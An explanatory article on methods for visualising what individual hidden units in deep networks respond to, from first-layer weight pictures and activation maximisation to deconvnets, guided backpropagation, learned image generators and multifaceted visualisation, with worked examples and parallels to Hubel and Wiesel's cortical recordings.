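# Visualising individual hidden units to understand and design deep networks

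## What is a hidden unit, and what can be seen in one?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of many units, also called neurons. A unit takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. The first layer takes in the raw data (for an image, the brightness of every pixel), the second takes in the activations of the first, and so on. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

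Training, not an engineer, determines what a hidden unit responds to. It adjusts up to billions of numbers and yields no description of the result. Visualising a unit after training is a way to find out what it responds to, by looking at the inputs that activate it most, at an image synthesised to activate it even more, or, in the simplest case, at the unit's own weights.

In a standard layer, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve, the nonlinearity or activation function. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, write a whole layer as

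$$h(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(b + Wx), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, each row of the matrix $W$ holds one unit's weights, and $b$ holds the biases. The sigmoid maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Many later networks use the ReLU instead, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function like these, adding layers would be pointless, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step.

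*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell" and "unit" interchangeably, as do most people in the field.

### Training with and without labels

In training with labels, every example comes with the right answer ("this is a school bus"), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Training without labels uses the examples alone and sets another task, typically to reconstruct the input or to model how likely it is. Erhan and colleagues recount that before 2006 nobody knew how to train deep, densely connected networks efficiently. The breakthrough was to train the layers one at a time without labels and use the result as a starting point for further training, so much of the early work on looking at units used networks trained without labels.

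One of three such models that come up repeatedly is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model with one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units. Connections run only between the two layers. Training raises the probability the model assigns to inputs like those in the training set.

A deep belief network is a stack of these machines, each trained to model the hidden activations of the one below. It can also generate new images by running from the top layer down to the pixels.

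A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy of an input, with some pixels set to zero or replaced by noise, and learns to reconstruct the original. Copying the input would reproduce the damage, so the hidden layer has to learn regularities in the data. These networks can also be stacked.

### What counts as a unit

In a densely connected layer, each row of $W$ corresponds to one unit. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of the image. This produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map. Researchers usually count the whole channel as one unit because every cell in the grid detects the same pattern in a different place. The region of the input that can affect one activation is its receptive field, which grows with depth. For example, a 3×3 filter on top of another 3×3 filter, each moving one pixel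 at a time, covers 5×5 pixels of the image.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a long list of numbers attached to it, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds something back. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, work on each token separately. The units people study are usually MLP neurons, which are single elements of a feed-forward block, read just after its nonlinearity.

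Such a neuron has input weights, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights, which determine what it then adds to the stream. In the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families of language models, the neurons are gated, meaning that each one computes two weighted sums and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the directions of a neuron's input and output weights in 12 models. The typical neuron in the early layers writes back something similar to what it reads, while in the last layers it tends to subtract what it reads. Understanding a unit therefore requires knowing what effect it has as well as what activates it. A cruder way to study that effect is ablation, which fixes the unit's activation at zero, or at its average, to see what the network then does worse.

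### Why a first-layer unit can be drawn

Take a unit in the first layer, with weights $w$, and an image $x$, both written as lists with one entry per pixel. The unit's total is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Treated as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel, the two lists satisfy

$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Now hold the length of $x$ fixed at some value $\rho$. The weights are fixed as well, so only the angle can vary, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $x$ points exactly along $w$:

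$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The bias adds the same amount for every image and the sigmoid rises whenever its argument rises, so neither changes which image gives the maximum. For example, with two pixels and weights (3, 4), the inputs (5, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 4) all have length 5 and give weighted sums of 15, 24 and 25.

The preferred image is therefore the weights, apart from overall brightness. A unit whose input is a 28×28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 weights, and laying them out as a 28×28 picture shows what the unit responds to most. *Visualizing Weights* explains that this also works in colour, because first-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the image. Erhan and colleagues note that for networks trained on digits, the pictures often look like pieces of pen stroke. For natural image patches they look like edges, or more exactly like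 Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides.

The "preferred image" depends on which inputs are allowed. Without the fixed length there is no maximum, because doubling the contrast of a good input doubles $w \cdot x$. If each pixel instead had to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the best input would be a hard-edged stencil of the filter, white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. Under the fixed-length constraint, the preferred image usually contains negative values, which no photograph has, so the usual convention is to draw zero as grey.

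### Why this fails from the second layer up

A second-layer unit's weights connect to first-layer units rather than pixels, so they can't be drawn directly as an image. Adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the second-layer unit's weight on it, gives an image that would represent the unit exactly if the first layer were linear.

It isn't linear, and Erhan and colleagues work out what that does. Write the unit's total as $\sum_k v_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the activation of first-layer unit $k$ and $v_k$ the weight on it. The direction in which to change the image so as to raise this total fastest is

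$$\sum_k v_k\, s_k (1 - s_k)\, w_k$$

This is the sum of filters again, except for the factor $s_k(1-s_k)$, which depends on the image. It is a quarter when a first-layer unit is halfway on and close to zero when the unit is fully on or fully off. The simple sum of filters is a fair guide when the first-layer units are all in their middle range, but otherwise the template changes from one image to the next.

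Suppose a second-layer unit becomes active if there is a vertical edge on the left or a vertical edge on the right. The summed picture shows two edges, though one is enough. Even the best picture would leave something out. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that an optimal stimulus is only one image, so it gives little information about the range of inputs over which the response stays the same. Perhaps for these reasons, pictures of weights are common for the first layer but rare for later ones. For higher layers, researchers mostly search for inputs that activate the unit, for example by activation maximisation, which adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation.

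### The precedent in the visual cortex

Physiologists were searching for the preferred inputs of single cells decades before anyone did the same for units in a network. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from several hundred cells in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats. They based their findings on 45 of these cells, observing each for two to nine hours.

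The breakthrough was an accident. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the two had been showing the cats light and dark spots, but the loudspeaker attached to the electrode stayed silent. In 1958, as they slid a glass slide into the projecting instrument, a cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the thin moving shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the spot on the slide, and it fired only when the shadow was close to one particular angle.

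For the 1959 paper, Hubel and Wiesel mapped each cell's receptive field, the area of the retina from which light can influence the cell. (The term in neural networks comes from physiology.) They shone a small spot on one place after another and noted where it raised the cell's firing and where it suppressed it. One cell responded weakly to a spot in the centre of its field, strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, and not at all to the same slit turned horizontal or to a large spot that covered the whole field. They explained these responses by excitation and inhibition adding together and cancelling. The field had an excitatory strip down the middle and inhibitory flanks, so a vertical slit collected excitation along the strip, while a horizontal one fell mostly on the flanks. This is close to computing $w \cdot x$ with positive weights in the strip and negative weights beside it, and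 the map of the field corresponds to the picture of a first-layer unit's weights.

The parallel extends to the difficulties. Hubel and Wiesel later distinguished these "simple" cells from "complex" ones, which also preferred one orientation but responded to a bar almost regardless of where it fell in the field, and had no separate excitatory and inhibitory regions to map. They proposed that a complex cell pools simple cells that share an orientation and differ in position, the same arrangement as in the left-or-right edge unit. The machine-gun cell was complex, and it was silent for hours before the slide went in. An experimenter who tries only spots can miss a cell's response to other stimuli.

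Why edges, though? Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, offered an answer that used no labels and no biology beyond one assumption. They described each patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, $I = \sum_i a_i \phi_i$, and let a learning algorithm choose the functions $\phi_i$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big(I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

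The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises codes that spread activity over many coefficients, so it favours sparse codes, in which only a few coefficients are active for any one image. One choice of $S$ was $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$, and others gave similar results. The constants $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ set the penalty's weight and scale.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 functions on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the functions became localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal components analysis, the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance in data, produced functions that spread over the whole patch and mostly resembled no known cortical cell. Olshausen and Field also probed each coefficient with single spots, as a physiologist would,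 and recovered fields very similar to the learned functions. The match to biology was loose in places. For example, the learned functions had an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells. They left complex cells as an open problem.

### Why a single unit might mean anything

The sparseness penalty in that experiment applies to each coefficient separately, so it is lower for an activity pattern concentrated on one coefficient than for an equally strong pattern shared between two. This favours solutions in which individual coefficients line up with things that occur in images. Ordinary networks often have no such penalty, but their nonlinearity also acts on one unit at a time.

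If a layer had no nonlinearity, we could apply any rotation to its activations, making each new unit a blend of the old ones, and reverse it in the next layer's weights. The network would still compute exactly the same function. Unit 17 would then be no more special than any blend of units, and there would be little point in asking what it stands for. A nonlinearity such as the ReLU stops the rotation from cancelling out. For example, the ReLU turns two units with totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the totals 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead.

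In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the axes that such an operation singles out a privileged basis. Asking what a single unit means only makes sense if the layer has a privileged basis. Having one may encourage the features a network represents to line up with single units, but doesn't guarantee it. Units that each represent one feature do occur in image networks. They seem rare in large language models, and one explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to find better units than the model's own.

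There is some direct evidence that the nonlinearity pulls activations towards its axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small autoencoders on digits and on small photographs, using activation functions designed to act along directions other than the units' own axes. He then measured what share of the activation vectors fell inside a narrow cone as the cone swung past those directions. In a typical case, with 24 units and 48 special directions, the share rose and fell in step with the directions after training but not before. The activations did not align with the units' own axes. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks. Bird grants, though, that alignment across a whole dataset only suggests that individual units match human concepts.

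A transformer's residual stream has some special axes, but they are probably not worth interpreting. Every block reads from and writes to the stream through a linear map, so the rotation argument applies and individual coordinates should have no particular meaning. For this reason people don't normally count them as units. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) nevertheless found that in a model with 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 that reached extreme values. They ruled out rounding error and the layers' normalisation step as causes, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post is titled *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations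 between the stream and the layers, the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well.

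## How do researchers find what makes a unit respond?

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes dataset-centric methods, which start with a collection of real images, from network-centric methods, which use only the trained network and build an image that makes the unit respond. Photographs contain many things that have nothing to do with the unit, while a synthetic image may look like nothing the network will ever process. Much of the later work combines the two approaches, and the resulting pictures usually include something that comes from the photographs rather than the unit.

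### Top-activating examples

The simplest method is to run every image in a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each one, and look at the images with the highest values, usually the top nine. For a channel, researchers record the highest activation anywhere in the grid, and it helps to crop the image to the receptive field at that position.

Every image found this way is real, and the ranking also includes images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article mostly about synthetic images, calls this range a big advantage of dataset examples.

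The images that activate a unit can be hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image causes the response. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The unit might be responding to the bird or to the branch, and the dataset may lack the images needed to tell which.

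Nine images can also be a poor sample of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays a network's activations live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. For one channel in the fifth layer, the top nine images all showed human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another channel had dog faces in its top nine but also responded to flowers on a blanket.

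### Weighted sums of lower-layer filters

Researchers can draw a second-layer unit by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the unit's weight on it. This takes little computation, but it ignores the nonlinearity. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, drew 200 second-layer units this way. They had trained a two-layer deep belief network on 14×14 patches of natural images, with a penalty that kept each unit inactive most of the time. Most of the second-layer weights were very small and a few were strongly positive or negative, so each sum involved only a handful of filters and was easy to read. Next to each sum they printed the filters with the strongest weights. A later extension draws third-layer units by adding up the second-layer pictures in the same way.

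The method needs no data or search, but researchers have to choose how many filters to keep. Erhan and colleagues kept 100, a number they admit they judged by eye. Keeping only the strongest few filters can mislead, because the others in the layer may matter when added together. The sum also ignores the nonlinearity that each further layer adds.

### Sampling with one unit clamped on

A deep belief network can generate images, which gives researchers another way to study its units. The network does this by alternately sampling the on-off states of its top two layers, each conditioned on the other. Erhan and colleagues "clamp" one unit, holding it at 1 while everything else varies. Every 100 rounds, they pass the current state down through the lower layers to produce an image. The average of many such images estimates $E[x \mid h = 1]$, the expected image given that the unit is on.

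The only setting to tune is the number of samples. However, the chain of samples can get stuck among similar states and miss whole groups of images. The method also works only for networks that can generate data, which rules out ordinary classifiers.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues' other method works for any network with a computable gradient. It looks for the input of a fixed length $\rho$ that gives the unit its highest activation:

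$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

Researchers start from random pixels. They compute the gradient of $h$, which measures how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, and move every pixel a little in the direction that increases the activation. They then rescale the image to length $\rho$ and repeat these steps until the activation hardly rises. Training works in a similar way, except that it changes the weights instead of the images.

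A two-pixel example shows how this differs from a weighted sum. Suppose a second-layer unit computes

$$u = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$$

and $x$ has length 1. At the starting point (0.6, 0.8), $u = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. Both ReLUs are on, so the gradient is (2, −1). A step of 0.5 times the gradient leads to (1.6, 0.3), and rescaling brings that back to (0.98, 0.18), where $u$ is 1.78. The next steps go as follows.

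| Step | Gradient | $x$ after rescaling | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (0.98, 0.18) | 1.78 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (0.99, −0.16) | 1.98 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (1.00, −0.08) | 1.99 |

After the second step $x_2$ is negative, so its ReLU is off and the gradient no longer pushes it down. Rescaling then shrinks $x_2$ towards zero, and $u$ approaches its maximum of 2 at (1, 0).

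The first-layer filters here are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weighted sum is (2, −1), or (0.89, −0.45) at length 1. That gives only $u = 1.79$, because making $x_2$ negative adds nothing after the ReLU and leaves less length for $x_1$.

The example also shows why the starting point can matter. If $x_1$ starts out negative, its ReLU outputs zero, the gradient has no component along $x_1$, and the search ends at $u = 0$ without finding the maximum. In general, gradient ascent guarantees at most a local maximum, an image that no small change improves.

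### What Erhan and colleagues found

Erhan and colleagues tried the three ways of building an image on two kinds of network, a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders, each with three hidden layers. One dataset had 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, which a program generated by stretching and bending digits from the standard MNIST collection. The other had 100,000 patches of 12×12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's natural images. For the digits, they used only networks trained without labels, because a deep belief network can't be sampled from after training with labels. They report that activation maximisation also converges in networks trained with labels, with similar results.

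For each second- or third-layer unit, they ran the ascent from nine random images, with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and kept the result with the highest activation. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset. They did not force pixels to stay between 0 and 1, because doing so gave worse results on the digits.

The researchers expected a third-layer unit's activation to have many local maxima. Surprisingly to them, most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were similar. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these units tend to have one dominant peak. The results may have been similar partly because all the starts came from the same kind of noise. In the two-pixel example, every start with both values positive reaches the same maximum, but other starts can fail.

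They also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's pattern back into the network, recorded every unit's activation, and normalised the results so that units that respond to nearly everything would not dominate. The strongest responses lay mostly on the diagonal of the resulting table, meaning that each pattern mainly excited the unit it came from.

The patterns became more complicated with depth. On digits, some third-layer units produced pseudo-digits. On natural images, second-layer units in the autoencoders produced corners, while those in the belief network produced a mixture of Gabor-like patterns and gratings (repeated parallel stripes). The belief network's first-layer filters had looked poor, without the clean edges of the autoencoders' filters, and Erhan and colleagues remark that anyone who had looked only at that layer might have dismissed the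 model.

How do the three methods compare? Bayes' rule connects clamped sampling to activation maximisation:

$$p(h=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h=1)\,p(h=1)}{p(x)}$$

If nearly all the samples with the unit on resemble a single image $x^+$, the right-hand side is close to zero everywhere else. Then $x^+$ is also the image most likely to turn the unit on, and the two methods agree. In practice they agreed only in part. On the digits, the average sample nearly always looked like either one digit or two overlaid digits, while activation maximisation gave something more like part of an image. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, because a sample also reflects the other units that happened to be on. The weighted sums seemed to capture only pieces of what activation maximisation found. Erhan and colleagues judged all this by eye and had no objective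 measure for the comparison.

With patches of 20×20 pixels instead of 12×12, the ascent no longer converged to a single pattern from different starting points, and the average of the clamped samples was no longer meaningful. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of the images. The earlier agreement between starting points is therefore good evidence about small networks on simple data, but rather weak evidence about anything else.

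Specificity has limits in larger networks too. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output of a photo classifier is likely to activate the output for the impala, a similar-looking antelope, and sometimes other units end up higher than the target. One solution is to maximise the logarithm of the softmax, a function that divides a share of 1 among all the units of a layer. With activations $a_j$ and shares $s_j = e^{a_j} / \sum_k e^{a_k}$, the gradient becomes

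$$\frac{\partial \log s_i}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$$

The second term lowers the activations of competing units, so the search favours inputs that distinguish the unit from its neighbours over those that activate it most. Without the logarithm, the gradient has an extra factor $s_i$, so it almost vanishes when the unit's share is small, as it usually is at the start. *Feature Visualization* nevertheless reports better-looking images from optimising the raw activations.

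### The deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that activation maximisation needs a careful starting point and shared the worry that a single optimal image hides a unit's invariances. They returned to the images that most strongly activated each unit and added a way to identify which parts of each image caused the response. They studied an eight-layer convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

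After the filters and the ReLU, some layers of such a network apply max-pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood. The deconvnet reverses these operations. Zeiler and Fergus run a photograph through the network, pick one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and then go down one layer at a time:

1. Unpool. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, so during the forward pass the network stores it in a "switch". If a 2×2 neighbourhood held 1, 5, 2 and 0, the switch records the second position. On the way down, the value goes back to that position and the other three get zero.
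2. Rectify. A ReLU removes negative values, since the activations being reconstructed can't be negative either.
3. Filter. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally (the transpose of the original operation), spread the values over the layer below.

Projecting the activation back to the input pixels gives an image that resembles a small piece of the photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. Zeiler and Fergus do this separately for each of a channel's nine strongest activations and print the results next to the original patches. The patches alone can leave it unclear what a channel responds to. For one fifth-layer channel, they had little in common, but the projections all highlighted the grass in the background.

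They tested the projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the channel's total activation at each position. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region the projection highlighted. This is a good check because it uses only the forward pass, though they show it for just three photographs. They also used the projections to redesign the first layers of AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time.

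### Guided backpropagation

The deconvnet closely resembles backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, which also works down through the layers with transposed filters. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the main difference is in what happens at a ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU was off in the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores the forward pass at this point and blocks the signal wherever it is negative. Guided backpropagation does both. For a signal arriving from above, the results are:

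| Method | Signal +3, ReLU was off | Signal −3, ReLU was on | Signal +3, ReLU was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Deconvnet | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | +3 |

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation for a network made only of convolutions, which has no pooling and therefore no switches. Adding max-pooling to the network after training made it possible to compare the methods with switches as well. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures and worked equally well with or without switches, whereas the deconvnet failed completely without them. This suggests that much of the structure in a deconvnet picture comes from the particular photograph, through the switches, rather than from the unit.

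The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard negative signals, which often mark something that suppresses the unit. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at (0.6, 0.8) is (2, −1), but both methods give a multiple of (1, 0). The second pixel lowers the unit's activation at that point, but it doesn't appear in the picture.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

Projections can only highlight what is already in a photograph. Seeing what a unit responds to apart from any photograph requires synthesising an image, and plain activation maximisation works badly on large classifiers. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a variant of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimising for long enough usually reveals some of what the unit detects,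 but fine, nonsensical patterns dominate the image.

Gradient ascent can raise a unit's activation enormously without drawing an object, partly because images have so many pixels. Over small distances these networks behave almost linearly, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. A 227×227 colour image has 154,587 values. Changing each by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 1,546 times the average size of the gradient per value, although no single change is visible.

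The patterns in these unrecognisable images are so fine partly because of the network's layout. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the ones between once. The gradient is therefore stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard in two dimensions. Pooling has a similar effect.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another reason why the gradient exaggerates fine detail. In the first layer, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest, because photographs contain much more coarse structure than fine. A second-layer unit that uses both probably needs larger weights on the fine filters. The gradient passes back through the same weights, which would amplify the fine detail.

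Erhan and colleagues hardly mention the problem, perhaps because their networks had no pooling or moving filters and their images had at most 784 pixels.

### Decay, blur and clipping

The remedies all restrict the search to images that look more natural. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues put this in a common form. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that image $x$ makes the chosen unit the most active in its layer, and let $p(x)$ be how plausible $x$ is as an image. Each step is then

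$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise}$$

Only the $\epsilon_1$ term involves the unit. The $\epsilon_2$ term, called the prior, would be the same for every unit in the network, and what it adds to the picture comes from the researcher's assumptions. Plain ascent amounts to using a prior under which all images are equally plausible.

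The simplest alternative is decay, which shrinks every pixel value by a small fraction at each step. This corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used decay on the output units of a large classifier and obtained images in which an object was just discernible.

Yosinski and colleagues combined decay with three further operations. They alternate between a gradient step and an operation $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

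$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Decay, $r(x) = (1-\theta)x$, keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. A Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, removes fine patterns as they form. A third operation sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, and a fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. Measuring each pixel's contribution by deleting it would take one pass through the network per pixel, so researchers estimate it by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value.

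Decay pulls colours towards the average training image, which zero represents in this network. Blur smooths the whole image and weakens even the edges that the unit responds to. Clipping produces an isolated object on an empty background, whether or not the unit's response depends on the background. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable and complementary images. Most of their published pictures use only very slight decay and a blur every fourth step. The pictures are legible partly because the settings were chosen to make them recognisable, so their legibility isn't evidence that they describe the units well. Later experiments tested this with human viewers.

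### Jitter and frequencies

*Feature Visualization* describes a different way to remove fine patterns. Before each gradient step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small amount. A checkerboard that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, while an eye or a wheel keeps most of its effect. Over many steps, the ascent therefore favours patterns that tolerate small movements. If a unit does depend on exact position or orientation, these random changes will tend to hide that.

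The article also changes what the ascent adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, where low frequencies make up broad areas and high frequencies make up fine detail. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths of the waves, scaled to match the strong low frequencies of photographs. To see why this helps, write the image as $x = Az$, where $z$ holds the new coordinates and $A$ is a fixed invertible matrix. By the chain rule, a gradient step on $z$ changes the image by

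$$\Delta x = \eta\, A A^{\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

The factor $AA^{\top}$ amplifies broad changes and damps fine ones. A similar change of coordinates for colour uses the correlations between red, green and blue in the training images.

Changing the coordinates adds no penalty, and an image that was a local maximum in pixel coordinates is still one in the new coordinates. But there are many local maxima, and the coordinates influence which one the ascent reaches. This is how the statistics of photographs affect the resulting image. A later method for deeper networks goes further and fixes the strength of every frequency.

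### A learned image generator

The most realistic pictures come from having a second network draw them. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, use a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers, the code $y$, into an image. They adjust the code instead of the pixels:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|\big)$$

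Here $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the unit under study, and $\lambda$, set to 0.005, keeps the code small. The gradient runs back from the unit through the image into the generator, and neither network's weights change.

The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a hidden layer of CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet. Its training rewarded images for being close to the original photograph, for having similar features in a third network, and for being classified as real by a fourth. The ascent can reach only images the generator can produce, which excludes almost all static.

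It also means that a convincing detail might come from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. They shuffled the quarters of the altered photographs for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They left the generator unchanged. The images generated for the altered classes' output units showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details respectively, while those for ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator alone doesn't determine how the images look.

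This is a strong test for properties that affect the whole image, but it is less informative about objects and backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the synthetic image for a "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass and not just to mowers. But photographs presumably show mowers mostly on grass, so a generator trained on them may draw the two together. In a survey three years later, Nguyen and two colleagues accept that, in general, a stronger prior increases the risk of a misleading picture.

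The generator also draws the faces of people and animals badly, which matters for units that detect faces. Its pictures are best when the network under study has the same architecture as the one the generator learned from. They get worse for GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet, so a blurry picture of a ResNet unit might be due more to the generator than to the unit. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognisable it is.

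### Several images per unit

All these remedies normally produce one kind of image per unit. Random restarts don't help much. According to the survey, different starts often converge to similar images in large classifiers also, even though a single unit there can respond to quite different things. Similar images from many starts are therefore weaker evidence that a unit has one preferred pattern.

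Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, choose the starting points from real images. For a hidden unit, they:

1. take the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most;
2. describe each image by its activations in a hidden layer, and compress these descriptions to two dimensions so that similar images lie close together;
3. divide the images into clusters, typically ten;
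4. average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster;
5. run activation maximisation from each average, with jitter and a smoothing step.

For the "bell pepper" output unit, this produces images of a single red pepper on white, green peppers on the plant and several other scenes. The images for units in the first two layers show no noticeable variety, but variety increases from the third layer upwards.

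The starting image contributes a general layout of colours and sometimes affects which objects appear. When Nguyen and colleagues started the ascent for the "fishing reel" unit from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of reels. The starting image doesn't always influence the result, however. For one hidden unit, ascents from images of a white photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog. The experimenter also chooses the number of clusters, so ten pictures don't mean that the unit responds to ten kinds of thing.

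*Feature Visualization* gets variety without any photographs, by optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For each image $a$ it computes a table $G_a$ of how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions, a rough summary of the image's textures. It then adds to the objective

$$-\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}$$

which is higher when the tables are less alike. The pressure to differ can create features that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes, so it needs checking too.

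Researchers can use one method to correct a conclusion drawn from another, as with one unit in GoogLeNet. A single optimised image contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that it detected fur instead. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur.

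## What do units detect in networks trained without labels?

A classifier that has to output "school bus" will probably contain units that respond to buses or parts of buses, because training rewards it for telling buses from other things. A network trained without labels gets no such reward. If one of its units responds to faces, detecting faces may help with the training task, or someone may have searched through so many units that one happened to fit.

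### Corners and junctions

Erhan and colleagues judged their corners and pseudo-digits by eye. A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had compared the second-layer units of their sparse deep belief network with recordings from real cells. The network had 400 first-layer units below the 200 second-layer ones, and its training set held 100,000 patches. The penalty that kept the units mostly inactive was

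$$\lambda \sum_j \Big|\, p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} E\big[h_j \mid v^{(l)}\big] \Big|^2$$

Here $v^{(l)}$ is one of the $m$ training patches, $h_j$ is the on-off state of unit $j$, and $p$ is the target for each unit's average activation, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second.

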